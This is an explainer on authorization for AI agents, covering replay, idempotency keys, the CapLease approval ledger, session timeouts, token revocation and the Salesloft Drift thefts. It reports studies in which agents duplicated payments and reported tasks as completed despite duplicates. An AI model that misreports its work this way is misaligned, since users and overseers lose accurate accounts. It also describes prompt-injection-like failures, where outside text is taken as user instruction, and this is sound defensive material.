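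References need protection too. The company Backslash Security points out that a server must check a reference together with the identity of the user who sends it, as it must with the handles that models carry. Körbächer's sample reference has only eight hexadecimal digits, which hold at most 32 unpredictable bits, so the bank should use longer random references.

Having the client carry the state has little advantage for a payment. The bank needs a record on the server anyway to make sure that it pays only once, and it already looks up Maria's session record with every request. It can store the payee, amount and account in the same database and give her assistant a reference to them. If she reports her laptop stolen while a payment is waiting for confirmation, the bank can delete the payment immediately. It could still use a packet for something minor, such as asking which month's statement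 she wants.

With either design, the server should check her permissions again before it continues, because they may have changed while the task was paused. If the packet or stored entry includes the session record's version number, the bank can see whether they have changed.

### Looking after the key

A server that carries state in packets must also protect its key, and an attacker who can run code on the server can probably copy it, as happened with SharePoint. A key-management service, which stores keys on separate machines, helps only partly. In the Python guide's sample, the server uses such a service to unlock a working key at startup, then keeps that key in memory because calling the service for every packet would be slow.

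The operator can limit how long a stolen key is useful by replacing it regularly. The Python guide describes how to do this without interrupting users:

1. Give every copy of the server the new key, but continue to make packets with the old one.
2. Once every copy has the new key, start making packets with it, but still accept those made with the old key.
3. After the last old packets have expired, ten minutes later by default, remove the old key.

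If a copy started using the new key too early, other copies would reject its packets. But this gradual method is wrong after a known theft, because the thief could keep forging packets until the last step. The operator should first fix whatever let the thief in, or the new key may be stolen too. The operator should then remove the old key from every copy at once, even though users with a paused task will have to start again.

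The operator can also limit what a forged packet can do. Körbächer advises that servers read returned state only as plain data and never turn it directly into program objects, as ASP.NET does with ViewState. A thief with the file service's key could then forge a packet that names Maria's files, but could not use the packet itself to run code on the server. If the service also checks that the user in the access token may delete each file, the thief would need Maria's token as well to delete her files.

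## Replay: making one approval count once

Replay means using a genuine message, credential or approval again when it should no longer count. A replayed message passes the integrity check that would catch a forgery, because it came from the right party and nobody has altered it. The glossary entry on replay resistance from NIST, the US standards agency, concerns attackers who capture a login message and send it again later. But many replays involve no attacker. An impatient customer or a program recovering from a crash can make the same payment twice.

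### A payment form submitted twice

Suppose Maria fills in a form on her bank's website to send her sister $500. She clicks "Pay", the page hangs, and she clicks again. Both requests carry her session cookie and the details she typed, so both pass every identity and integrity check.

Many websites respond to a completed form by redirecting the browser to a receipt page. Refreshing then reloads the receipt instead of sending the form again, but the redirect doesn't help if Maria clicks twice before the first request finishes.

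A nonce, a value that the server accepts only once, is more reliable. DPoP proofs and Kodathala's signed messages both include single-use numbers of this kind. For a form, the server can put a random one-time token in a hidden field and mark it as used when the form arrives. Maria's second click sends the same token, and the server refuses it.

However, Maria can't tell from the refusal whether she has paid. If the connection dropped before the bank's first reply arrived, she sees only an error. If she opens the form again to be safe, the server gives her a new token, and submitting the form sends another $500.

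Idempotency keys solve part of this problem. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a daily limit to $2,000 is idempotent, but paying $500 is not. An idempotency key is a unique value that the client attaches to a request and repeats with every retry, so that the server can recognize the retry. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article from the payment company Stripe, goes through three ways a request can fail:

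- **The connection fails at the start.** The server first sees the key on the retry and makes the payment.
- **The connection fails midway.** The server finds the unfinished work under that key and completes it.
- **The reply gets lost.** The server finds the finished payment and sends the saved result again.

The client can safely resend the request with the same key in all three cases, so it doesn't have to determine which one happened.

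Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how Stripe saves the first result for each key, even a server error, and returns it for every later request with that key. If a later request has different details, such as $600 instead of $500, Stripe returns an error. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with a deleted key as new.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a common standard, but the draft expired in April 2026. It lists 19 implementations, which use several names for the key. Like MCP's guidance on handles, it recommends that servers store each key together with something that identifies the client.

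### Why agents ask again

When a browser resends a form, it sends the same data, including the key, but an agent writes a new tool call each time. It may retry after a timeout, or make a new plan after an unclear reply and include the transfer again. It may delegate the job to a subagent that doesn't know about the first attempt. After a crash, its software may restart from a point before the transfer.

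Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how this defeats one-time tokens. Suppose Maria asks her general-purpose assistant to send the $500:

1. Maria confirms the transfer once.
2. The software that issues authorizations creates a single-use token, *z*₁.
3. The assistant uses *z*₁ and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost.
4. The assistant asks to make the transfer again. The issuer would refuse *z*₁, but it has no rule against creating a new token, *z*₂.
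5. The payment service has never seen *z*₂, so it accepts it. Maria's sister now has $1,000.

Both tokens worked exactly once, as designed, but the system used Maria's single approval twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

The study measured how often agents make such repeat requests. It tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times for a total of 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of these (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again.

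| What went wrong | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the problem doesn't come from one weak model.

Careful agents can avoid many duplicate actions, such as second payments. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated tasks with billing, email and other services. When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Li had instructed the models to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models for faults that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

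Checking fails when the original request is still on its way. The agent looks, finds no payment and sends a second request, and then the first one arrives. Here the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw a normal success and had no reason to check. Maria's assistant would probably not tell her about a duplicate, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with one.

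### Counting approvals instead of tokens

Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, counts how often the system has used an approval, whatever tokens it has issued. To do this, it needs a definition of "the same action" that doesn't depend on a token:

σ = (*P*ᵤ, *h*𝒸, *h*ₐ, *R*)

Here *P*ᵤ is the user, *h*𝒸 and *h*ₐ are fingerprints of the operation and its complete arguments, and *R* is the resource it affects, such as Maria's current account. An approval is then

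α = (σ, *e*ᵤ, *b*)

where *e*ᵤ identifies one occasion on which the user confirmed the action, and *b* is the budget, the number of times the action may happen. For Maria's transfer, *b* = 1.

The record also specifies which program may carry out the action, in which session and for which task. These details restrict the approval's use but aren't part of its identity, so the assistant doesn't gain another $500 to spend by handing the transfer to a subagent or starting a new session.

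CapLease sets three limits for each approval:

*N*_issue ≤ *b*
*N*_admit ≤ *b*
*N*_effect ≤ *b*

*N*_issue is the number of uses the system makes available, *N*_admit is the number it allows to start, and *N*_effect is the number that happen in the outside world. Each has its own limit because the limits can fail separately. Two subagents might start the same authorized transfer at once, which exceeds the limit on *N*_admit but not the one on *N*_issue. If a payment service carries out one admitted request twice, that exceeds only the limit on *N*_effect.

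A database called the ledger divides each approval into *b* slots. Each slot passes through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed

Issuing creates a record for the pair (σ, *e*ᵤ). The ledger allows only one record per pair, so a repeat request gets the existing record back. Preparing marks a slot as started, in a single step that only one program can win if several try at once. It also creates the idempotency key

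*k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ *tool*)

from the record's number ν, the slot's number *j* and the name of the tool. The slot becomes Committed when the tool returns a receipt with the same key.

With CapLease, the lost acknowledgement plays out like this:

| Event | State of the slot | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Maria confirms the transfer | Issued | $0 |
| The assistant starts it | Prepared | $0 |
| The bank pays, but the acknowledgement gets lost | Prepared | $500 |
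| The assistant asks for a new authorization and gets the old record | Prepared | $500 |
| The assistant's software sends the transfer again with the same key, and the bank returns its saved receipt | Committed | $500 |
| A subagent asks to make the transfer again, and the ledger refuses | Committed | $500 |

The ledger marks the slot Prepared before the payment because the ledger and the payment service usually can't update their records in one step, so a crash can always fall between the two. If the ledger marked the slot after the payment, a crash between the two steps would leave the money gone and the approval apparently unused. With the slot marked first, the recovery software finds a Prepared slot after a crash and uses the same key to find out what happened.

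Maria can cancel an approval only while the slot is Issued. Once it is Prepared, the payment may already have gone out.

### How it compares with other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four other systems in 282 test workflows. Three of them, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, mainly decide whether to allow an action. Progent applies privilege rules, PACT also tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority at the moment of action. The fourth, SUDP (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), is designed to let agents use passwords and keys without seeing them. The table shows how often each kind of failure got through.

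| System | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three systems don't keep count of used approvals, so their 100% rates in the last two columns are expected. CapLease in turn depends on a system like these to check authority. Without that check in front of it, CapLease let through every unauthorized first action.

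In SUDP, the user's own device signs a grant for one exact operation, and the signature covers a random value that works only once, so a new grant normally needs a new signature from the user. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, an earlier confirmation was enough to obtain a new grant. That could happen if a program signs on the user's behalf, which Yu and colleagues allow. If Maria signs on her own phone, she would see the second request, though she might still approve it if she thought the first transfer had failed.

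The server ledger in the last row is the most useful comparison for a bank. CapLease gives the program that carries out the action a signed document listing what the program may do. The server ledger keeps the same records in the same database but hands out only a reference to them. It prevented replay just as well, so the protection comes from the stored count, not from the form of the token. A bank that already keeps Maria's session record in a database can add a table of approvals instead of adopting a new kind of token.

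Both designs also passed all tests of simultaneous requests, delegation and cancellation. In 12,000 trials that killed and restarted the software at twelve points, no used approval became usable again. The software averaged 0.92 milliseconds per action. As with Kodathala's gateway, these results mainly confirm that the code implements its rules correctly. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, and a real system is more likely to fail because one of them doesn't hold.

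### Does the payment service honour the key?

The ledger can limit how often a payment starts, but only the payment service can prevent one request from having two effects. When Xu and colleagues used a service that ignored the key, duplicates reappeared. Jena and Dalal warn that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless the server's documentation says it will.

Li proves that an agent can't make up for this by checking more carefully. Suppose a request times out, and the service doesn't recognize keys. If the request never arrived, an agent that always finishes its work must resend it within some time *T*. If the request is instead delayed and takes longer than *T* + λ to arrive, where λ is the delay before a completed payment shows up in the records, the agent sees exactly the same things until it resends. It therefore resends in both cases, and in the second Maria pays twice.

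Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result 99% of the time. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result only 84% of the time. Agents did better on actions they had no way to check. The strongest models duplicated 13% of those, compared with about 30% of actions they could check but not safely repeat. They duplicated fewer of the actions they couldn't check because they usually asked a human operator about them instead of relying on an out-of-date record.

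Giving every action an idempotency key cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the delayed-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Software, not the model, should therefore attach the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for retrying a timed-out request and a second key that was useless for that purpose. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials when the prompt labelled the useless one "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

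AWS's guide for agent developers, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, warns against making a new random key or using the current time at each retry, because the service won't recognize the new key. It recommends computing the key from the workflow's number, the type of task and the content of the request. But an agent's model might word the request differently on a retry, writing "for rent" in the payment note the first time and "rent" the second, which changes the key. CapLease avoids this by computing the key from the ledger's own numbers.

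Keys also expire. If the assistant crashes on Monday and restarts on Thursday, a service with Stripe's rules may have deleted the key, in which case it would treat the retry as a new payment. The assistant's software should look for the original payment before retrying, and if it can't find out what happened, it should ask Maria.

### Are two requests the same action?

The ledger can count correctly only if equivalent requests have the same fingerprint. The assistant might write the amount as "500" or "500.00", and the payee as "my sister" or as an account number. Software must convert each version to one standard form before computing the fingerprint, which requires separate rules for every tool. Ordinary websites can also compare requests too strictly. AWS gives the example of a shop that uses an entire web request as its key and so charges the customer twice when a technical header changes.

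Xu and colleagues tested their rules on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. The tool-specific rules cut the number of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%) and never treated requests with different effects as equivalent.

That second result matters more because if the software treats payments to two different people as the same action, Maria's approval of one would also cover the other. If it fails to recognize a repeat, CapLease should still refuse the repeat, because Maria's confirmation is for an action with a different fingerprint. The danger then is that the assistant asks her to confirm again and she does. Finding no errors in 324 pairs is encouraging, though a true error rate of nearly 1% could produce the same result.

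### Are the tool's description and the records correct?

CapLease applies only to actions that the system knows to be risky, and it learns this from each tool's description. Xu and colleagues introduced one kind of error at a time into 9,584 security tests:

| Trusted information | Unsafe actions that got through |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0% |
| A tool that changes something is marked "read-only" | 97.1% |
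| Text from outside counts as the user's instruction | 94.1% |
| The organization's policy is missing | 1.5% |

In a separate test, signing tool descriptions caught all 27 attempts to relabel a risky tool as harmless, and leaving them unsigned caught none. But a signature doesn't help if the description was wrong from the start. A bank writes its own tools' descriptions and can review them. Maria's general-purpose assistant may connect to tools from dozens of companies, and one labeling mistake could leave a payment tool unprotected.

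If a poor connection makes Maria's phone show the same question twice, both answers must count as one confirmation, or she will have approved two transfers. The ledger of used approvals must also never return to an earlier state. If a bank restores yesterday's backup after a disk failure, all the approvals used today could become valid again.

### When Maria means it twice

Sometimes a second identical request is intentional. Maria may want to send her sister another $500, and you can't tell from the contents of the request whether she does. Amazon has the same problem with server rentals. According to an Amazon article on safe retries, quoted on the web annotation service Hypothesis, a customer who sends the same request twice may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore asks the caller to attach an identifier to each request, so that a request with the same identifier is treated as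 a retry and one with a different identifier as a new order.

This works if the caller knows whether the customer wants a second transfer. An agent that has lost track of the first transfer doesn't know, and would attach a new identifier to a retry. CapLease therefore relies on the user's confirmation. It treats a request with the same σ and *e*ᵤ as a repeat, however many times the assistant sends it. If Maria confirms again, *e*ᵤ changes and the request counts as a new payment.

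A new confirmation is good evidence only if Maria knows about the first payment. Suppose she writes "send it again" because the assistant told her the transfer had timed out. If the bank shows its usual confirmation screen, she will probably approve it and pay twice. The bank should first check its records, tell her that her sister received $500 at 10:07, and ask whether she wants to send another $500. If the first payment is still in progress, the bank should say so and suggest that she wait.

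A budget above one makes it harder to recognize a retry. Suppose Maria approves five weekly payments of $50 to her cleaner, so *b* = 5. The first payment succeeds and the ledger marks its slot as Committed, but the assistant restarts from an older saved state and requests the payment again. Four slots are left, so the ledger allows a second payment in the same week. All three limits still hold, because the cleaner never receives more than five payments, but she gets two this week and none in the fifth. The bank can prevent this by assigning each slot to a date. If the assistant requests this Friday's payment again, the bank doesn't pay twice because that slot is already used, and the assistant can't use next week's slot early.

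When the ledger refuses a request, it should give the agent a reason. In 100 tasks that included attacks, Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used that feedback to make a new plan. For Maria's transfer, the most helpful reply is the receipt for the first payment, because it shows the agent that the money has arrived and it doesn't need to ask again.

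## When a login or credential should expire

Counting approvals correctly does not help if the login behind them is out of date. Maria typed her password at 10:02, and by midnight somebody else may have her laptop. Her chat's session record had one fixed expiry, 15 minutes after login. Real sites combine several limits because each addresses a different risk.

| Limit | What happens | Risk it limits |
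|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout | The session ends after a set time without activity | Maria walks away and somebody else sits down |
| Absolute timeout | The session ends a set time after login, however busy it is | A thief keeps a stolen session active |
| Re-authentication | The user proves her identity again, and both timers restart | A different person has taken over since the login |
| Step-up authentication | The user gives fresh or stronger proof before a risky action | Whoever holds the session tries to do serious harm with it |
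| Revocation | The system ends a permission before it would have expired | A theft, a dismissal or a mistake that no timer could anticipate |

A site needs both an idle timeout and an absolute timeout. OWASP's *Session times out after inactivity* points out that a thief with a live session can keep the idle timer from running out by sending occasional requests. An absolute timeout ends the stolen session anyway, but one short enough to protect an unattended laptop would keep logging out customers in the middle of a task.

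The server has to enforce all of these limits. NIST's *Session Management* forbids sites from relying on a cookie's expiry date, because the browser controls the cookie. For the same reason, the bank must invalidate Maria's session record when she presses "Log out". If the page only deletes the cookie from her browser, any copy of the cookie still works. MITRE's *CWE-613* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covered both this mistake and overly long timeouts until October 2026, when MITRE retired it and gave each mistake its own entry.

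### Current limits

NIST sets its limits by assurance level. The lowest level accepts a password alone, the middle one requires two factors, and the highest requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, plus a second factor. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives these figures for SP 800-63B-4, the current edition of its login guidelines:

| Level | Absolute timeout | Idle timeout | After an idle timeout |
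|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | Optional | No special rule |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) | A password or biometric check is enough if the absolute limit has not passed |
| 3 | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) | Full login |

Sites must set an absolute limit on how long a login lasts at every assurance level, even where NIST only recommends the limit's length. NIST's final text, which replaced the public draft of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) in July 2025, is more relaxed than the previous edition. That edition's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* required a new login at level 2 after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity.

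OWASP has gone further and dropped fixed numbers from its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a checklist for testing web applications. In version 4, *Re-authentication occurs periodically* set limits between 15 minutes and 30 days. In *V7*, the chapter on sessions in version 5.0, OWASP argues that no single limit suits every application. Developers must instead choose and document an idle and an absolute timeout, and justify any departure from NIST's figures.

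Version 5.0 is more specific about how sessions end. At its basic level, a session must be unusable after logout or expiry, and disabling an account must end all its sessions. The middle level requires that users can see and end their own sessions, and that administrators can end anyone's. After a password change, the application must also offer to end the user's other sessions. Changing an email address or phone number that affects login requires full re-authentication. Only the strictest level requires step-up authentication, or another second check, before a sensitive transaction. A bank should meet that level, because attackers have more reason to steal a session if it lets them move money without a further check.

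Y-Security's *Testing Session Timeout* (2022), a copy of OWASP's testing guide, recommends an idle timeout of at most 15 minutes for home banking and accepts an hour for a public forum.

### Tokens that need no lookup

These rules are easy to apply when the server looks up a session record on every request. Many services instead use self-contained tokens, which hold the user's ID, the scopes and the expiry time, much as SCS cookies do. The issuer signs each token, so any service that has the issuer's public key can check it without querying a database. The check is fast and still works when the database is down.

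As with those cookies, the drawback is revocation. If Maria logs out at 10:05 and her token lasts until 11:00, a copy of it works for another 55 minutes. OWASP suggests three remedies:

- **Keep a list of ended tokens.** Every service has to check the list, but an entry can be removed once its token would have expired anyway.
- **Store a cut-off time for each user.** Services refuse any token issued to Maria before that time. One value per user is enough, but it logs her out everywhere.
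- **Change a signing key that belongs to that user.** Her old tokens then fail the signature check, but the issuer has to manage a key for every user.

All three bring back some form of lookup.

Systems usually compromise by combining short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens. The access token might last ten minutes, and services accept it without a lookup. The refresh token goes only to the authorization server, which looks it up. The bank therefore checks its records once every ten minutes instead of at every request, and revoking the refresh token takes full effect within ten minutes. A shorter access token lifetime makes revocation take effect sooner but requires more lookups by the authorization server.

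A thief might copy the refresh token too. With rotation, the server issues a new refresh token at each refresh and cancels the old one. If the thief uses Maria's token before her assistant does, the assistant will send a cancelled token the next time it tries to refresh. The server can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it cancels the whole series and Maria has to log in again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens and requires rotation for public clients, which are programs such as phone apps that can't store a secret securely.

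As with payment retries, rotation can go wrong when the server's reply gets lost. The legitimate assistant sends the old refresh token again, and the server treats this as a theft. Some servers avoid this by accepting the old token for a few more seconds. Rotation also detects a theft only when both copies of the token are used. If the assistant refreshes every ten minutes, the server can detect a theft quickly, but if it runs only once a month to pay the rent, a theft could go unnoticed for weeks.

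### Ten minutes or thirty days

Write *L* for a token's lifetime, *a* for its age when the thief copies it, and *D* for the time from the theft until a revocation takes effect. The thief can use the token for

*E* = min(*L* − *a*, *D*)

If nobody can revoke the token, *D* is infinite and only the lifetime matters. Suppose a thief copies a brand-new token (*a* = 0) that can read Maria's transactions, and three days later the bank learns of the theft and revokes her tokens.

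| What the thief has | Services check tokens without a lookup | Services look up every token |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute access token | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Thirty-day access token | 30 days | 3 days |
| Ten-minute access token and its refresh token, without rotation | 3 days and up to 10 minutes | 3 days |

At one request per second, a stolen token allows 600 requests in ten minutes and about 2.6 million in thirty days. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life and no one revokes the token, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is five minutes or fifteen days. The ratio is still 4,320 to 1.

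The last row shows that the ten-minute figure can be misleading. Once a thief has the refresh token, the access token's short lifetime hardly matters, and he keeps his access roughly until somebody notices the theft.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, kept OAuth tokens that let Drift read and write data in those companies' other systems, above all Salesforce, which many companies use for sales and support records. The Record's *Salesloft* summarizes an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there.

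*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the incident, dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts to at least August 8 through August 18. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the thieves had refresh tokens and that Google knew of over 700 organizations that might be affected. Because the tokens were genuine, the thieves did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

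Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published an unusually detailed timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The intruder first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| August 13–16 | The intruder returns several times and studies the data |
| August 17 | The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
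| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

A token that expired after ten minutes would still have lasted long enough for the export. It might have made the days of preparation harder, but only if the intruder could not renew it. An idle timeout would also have done little to stop the intruder, who was inactive for almost 48 hours before August 16 and then logged in again. Larsen and colleagues sensibly advise companies to set session timeouts in Salesforce, but an intruder can use the same credential to open another session after one times out.

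Revocation ended the thieves' access to Salesforce 12 days after the first known theft, but it did not at first cover every stolen token. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers in an August 20 notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens. The thieves also had tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and hundreds of other services. On August 9 they had used some to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28, and only then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

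The stolen data contained more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. The lifetimes of these tokens were unrelated to those of Drift's credentials.

The Drift attack, in which nobody tricked the language model, shows the risk of storing credentials behind an agent. A service that acts for thousands of customers while they are away has to hold tokens that work without them, and a thief who copies those tokens can act for all of the customers at once. Customers can limit the damage by giving each connection narrow scopes and removing connections they no longer use. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week.

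### Passing the news on

Revocation is slower when several companies are involved. Many people log in to one identity provider, such as their employer's login service, which then vouches for them to other sites. NIST notes that each site's session begins and ends independently of the provider's. If Maria's employer blocks her account at noon, a site that she opened at 11:00 may let her continue all afternoon. The provider's session can also outlast the site's. When the site's session expires and it asks the provider for a new login, the provider may vouch for her again without asking her for anything.

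IT Brief UK reports that federated systems had no way to pass on security changes after the first login, so sessions could stay exposed for days or weeks. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved final specifications to address this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events that concern sessions.

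Suppose Maria reports her work laptop stolen. Her employer's login service ends its own session with her and sends a "session revoked" event to every cooperating service. Each service can then respond in its own way, for example by ending her session or asking her to log in again. A service that accepts self-contained tokens still needs somewhere to record the event, or it will keep accepting her old token.

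The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three events, which are a revoked session, a changed credential, and a device that no longer meets the organization's security rules. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies adopting the standards. Tulshibagwale co-wrote CAEP and works for a company that adopted it, so the list is better evidence of interest than of how many sessions the signals protect.

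The standard covers agents. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) write in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* that receivers can use the events to reduce the access of "human or robotic users". A bank that revokes an agent's session could therefore notify every service the agent is using. But somebody has to notice the problem first, so a signal sent on August 20 would not have shortened the 12 days before it.

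### An agent that is never idle

Idle timeouts rely on requests coming from a person. OWASP's *Test Session Timeout* defines idle time as time without activity by the user, then measures it from the last web request. For someone clicking through pages, time since the last activity and time since the last request are nearly the same. Even before agents arrived, automatic requests could make them differ. According to Auth0, a login-software company, a silent login check that runs in the background also resets Auth0's idle timer.

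An agent can keep sending requests after the user has left. Suppose Maria asks her bank's agent at 10:10 to tell her when her salary arrives, then leaves the room. The agent checks her account every five minutes. If the bank counts every request as activity, its 15-minute idle timer never runs out, and her session stays open until the absolute limit, which is 22:02 for a 12-hour session that began at 10:02. If the bank counts only what Maria does, the session ends at 10:25. NIST's definition supports the second reading because it refers to activity "from the subscriber", meaning the person who logged in.

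A scheduled agent runs without a user present, so there is no user to time out. If Maria's general-purpose assistant pays her rent at 3 a.m. on the first of the month, it can't ask her for a password, and she may not have used it for weeks. It relies on a refresh token instead. NIST forbids sites from treating an access token alone as evidence that the user is present, so a bank that requires the customer's presence for a payment needs separate evidence of it.

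OWASP's standard rules out fixed keys for managing sessions, though developers may be tempted to give one to a scheduled agent. A permanent key can also keep working after the person who set up the agent leaves. If an employee sets up an agent that emails a sales report every Monday, and her company closes her account, her browser sessions end under the rule on disabled accounts. But the reports will keep going out unless the company has recorded the agent's key under her name.

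An expired login does not protect information already in the conversation. When somebody reopens Maria's chat the next day, the payment tool will not act on her old statement that she has logged in, because the session record has expired. But the context still contains her balance, which the model reported at turn 6. Anyone at the keyboard can scroll up to read it or ask the model to repeat it, and neither requires a tool call that the bank's code could block. The bank therefore has to check the login before it displays the old conversation or sends it to the model.

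*From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) describes a workplace agent with this kind of check. Every message includes the employee's login token. Before the agent receives the message, the company's server verifies the token and confirms that the employee owns the session. The agent never sees the token. An expired login therefore blocks the next message, whatever earlier turns contain. But because the check applies only to incoming messages, it does not stop a task that is already running when the login expires.

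### Options for agents

**Counting only human activity** suits a bank's own chat. The bank's software knows which requests came from Maria's browser and which from the agent, so it can let only her messages and clicks reset the timer. However, useful work stops while she is at lunch. To reduce this problem, the bank can split the session in two. After 15 minutes without Maria, the agent may still check for her salary, but nobody can read the chat or request a payment until she logs in again. The method works badly for an outside assistant, because all its requests reach the bank from the same software. The assistant could label some of them as coming from Maria, but the bank would have no way to verify the labels.

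**Tying the credential to a task** suits scheduled work. The assistant gets a token that can make one $900 payment to Maria's landlord between the first and the third of the month. The token expires when the payment goes through or when the third has passed, whichever comes first. A thief who copied it could only make that payment. The deadline is necessary because an assistant that crashes never reports that it has finished.

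Somebody has to describe the task in advance, which is easy for a rent payment but hard for "find me a cheaper electricity contract". That search might take ten minutes or two weeks and involve companies nobody has thought of yet. If the token is too narrow, the agent gets stuck. Developers who tire of this will ask for broader scopes and longer lifetimes, and end up with something close to an ordinary refresh token.

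**Checking at the moment of action** makes revocation take effect almost at once. Before each payment, the tool looks up whether the login or grant is still valid, however recently it last checked. Kodathala's measurements of his gateway suggest that the delay is negligible for a single bank. The bigger drawback is that the bank depends on the store that holds the records. If the store fails, the bank must either stop all payments or let some through unchecked. Services that belong to other companies can't read the bank's records, so they need a way to query the bank or a signal when something changes. The tool also has to keep checking during long actions, since an export that starts with a valid permission may still be running an hour after the bank revokes that permission.

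This check shows that the permission still exists, but not that Maria is there or still wants the payment. For that, the agent has to **pause and ask again**. The application saves the unfinished task, sends a notification to her phone and continues once she confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. Of the four options, only this one gets new evidence from a person, and it is the slowest. If the question arrives at 3 a.m., the rent isn't paid until she wakes up and confirms. The saved task must last that long, so the ten-minute default in MCP's toolkits would be far too short, and the bank should keep the task on its own server. When Maria answers at 8 a.m., the payment code should read her balance again instead of relying on the figure from the night before.

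Asking too often is also a mistake, because people who see the same request many times stop reading it. But most of these requests are predictable. NIST lets sites warn users shortly before a session ends so that they can extend it. An agent's software can do the same much earlier, because it has the credential's expiry time and the task schedule. If Maria's authorization runs out at midnight and the rent is due at 3 a.m., the software can prompt her at 8 p.m. to renew it.

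## When an approval should stop counting

An old approval can be invalid even when the agent's credential is still valid. Suppose on March 1 Maria tells her bank's agent to pay her landlord $900 on the first of every month without asking her. In late June she moves out and forgets to cancel the payments. On July 1 the credential still works, and the payee and amount match what she approved, but she no longer owes the rent.

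An approval has three parts: the actions it covers, the circumstances in which the user gave it, and the period for which it lasts. Write *S* for the set of actions, *C* for the circumstances and *T* for the end of the period. The approval should count for an action *x* at time *t* only if

*x* ∈ *S*, *C* still holds at *t*, and *t* < *T*

and only if Maria has neither withdrawn it nor used it up. Software can easily store *S* and *T*. *C* is harder, because Maria never said "as long as I live there".

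A time limit is a crude substitute for *C*. With a limit of one year, the agent makes eight payments after Maria has left, totaling $7,200. With a limit of one month, she has to approve every payment, which is what she wanted to avoid. Expiry by change of circumstances would end the approval on the day she moved, but the bank would first have to find out about the move.

### Checking first and acting later

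Operating systems have a small-scale version of this problem. Suppose a program checks that a user may write to `report.txt`, then opens the file by name. If the name starts referring to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the open file, or to combine the check and the action in one step that nothing can interrupt.

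An approval is a check by a person that an agent may rely on months later. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison and uses the term "residual authority" for permission that outlasts the reason for it.

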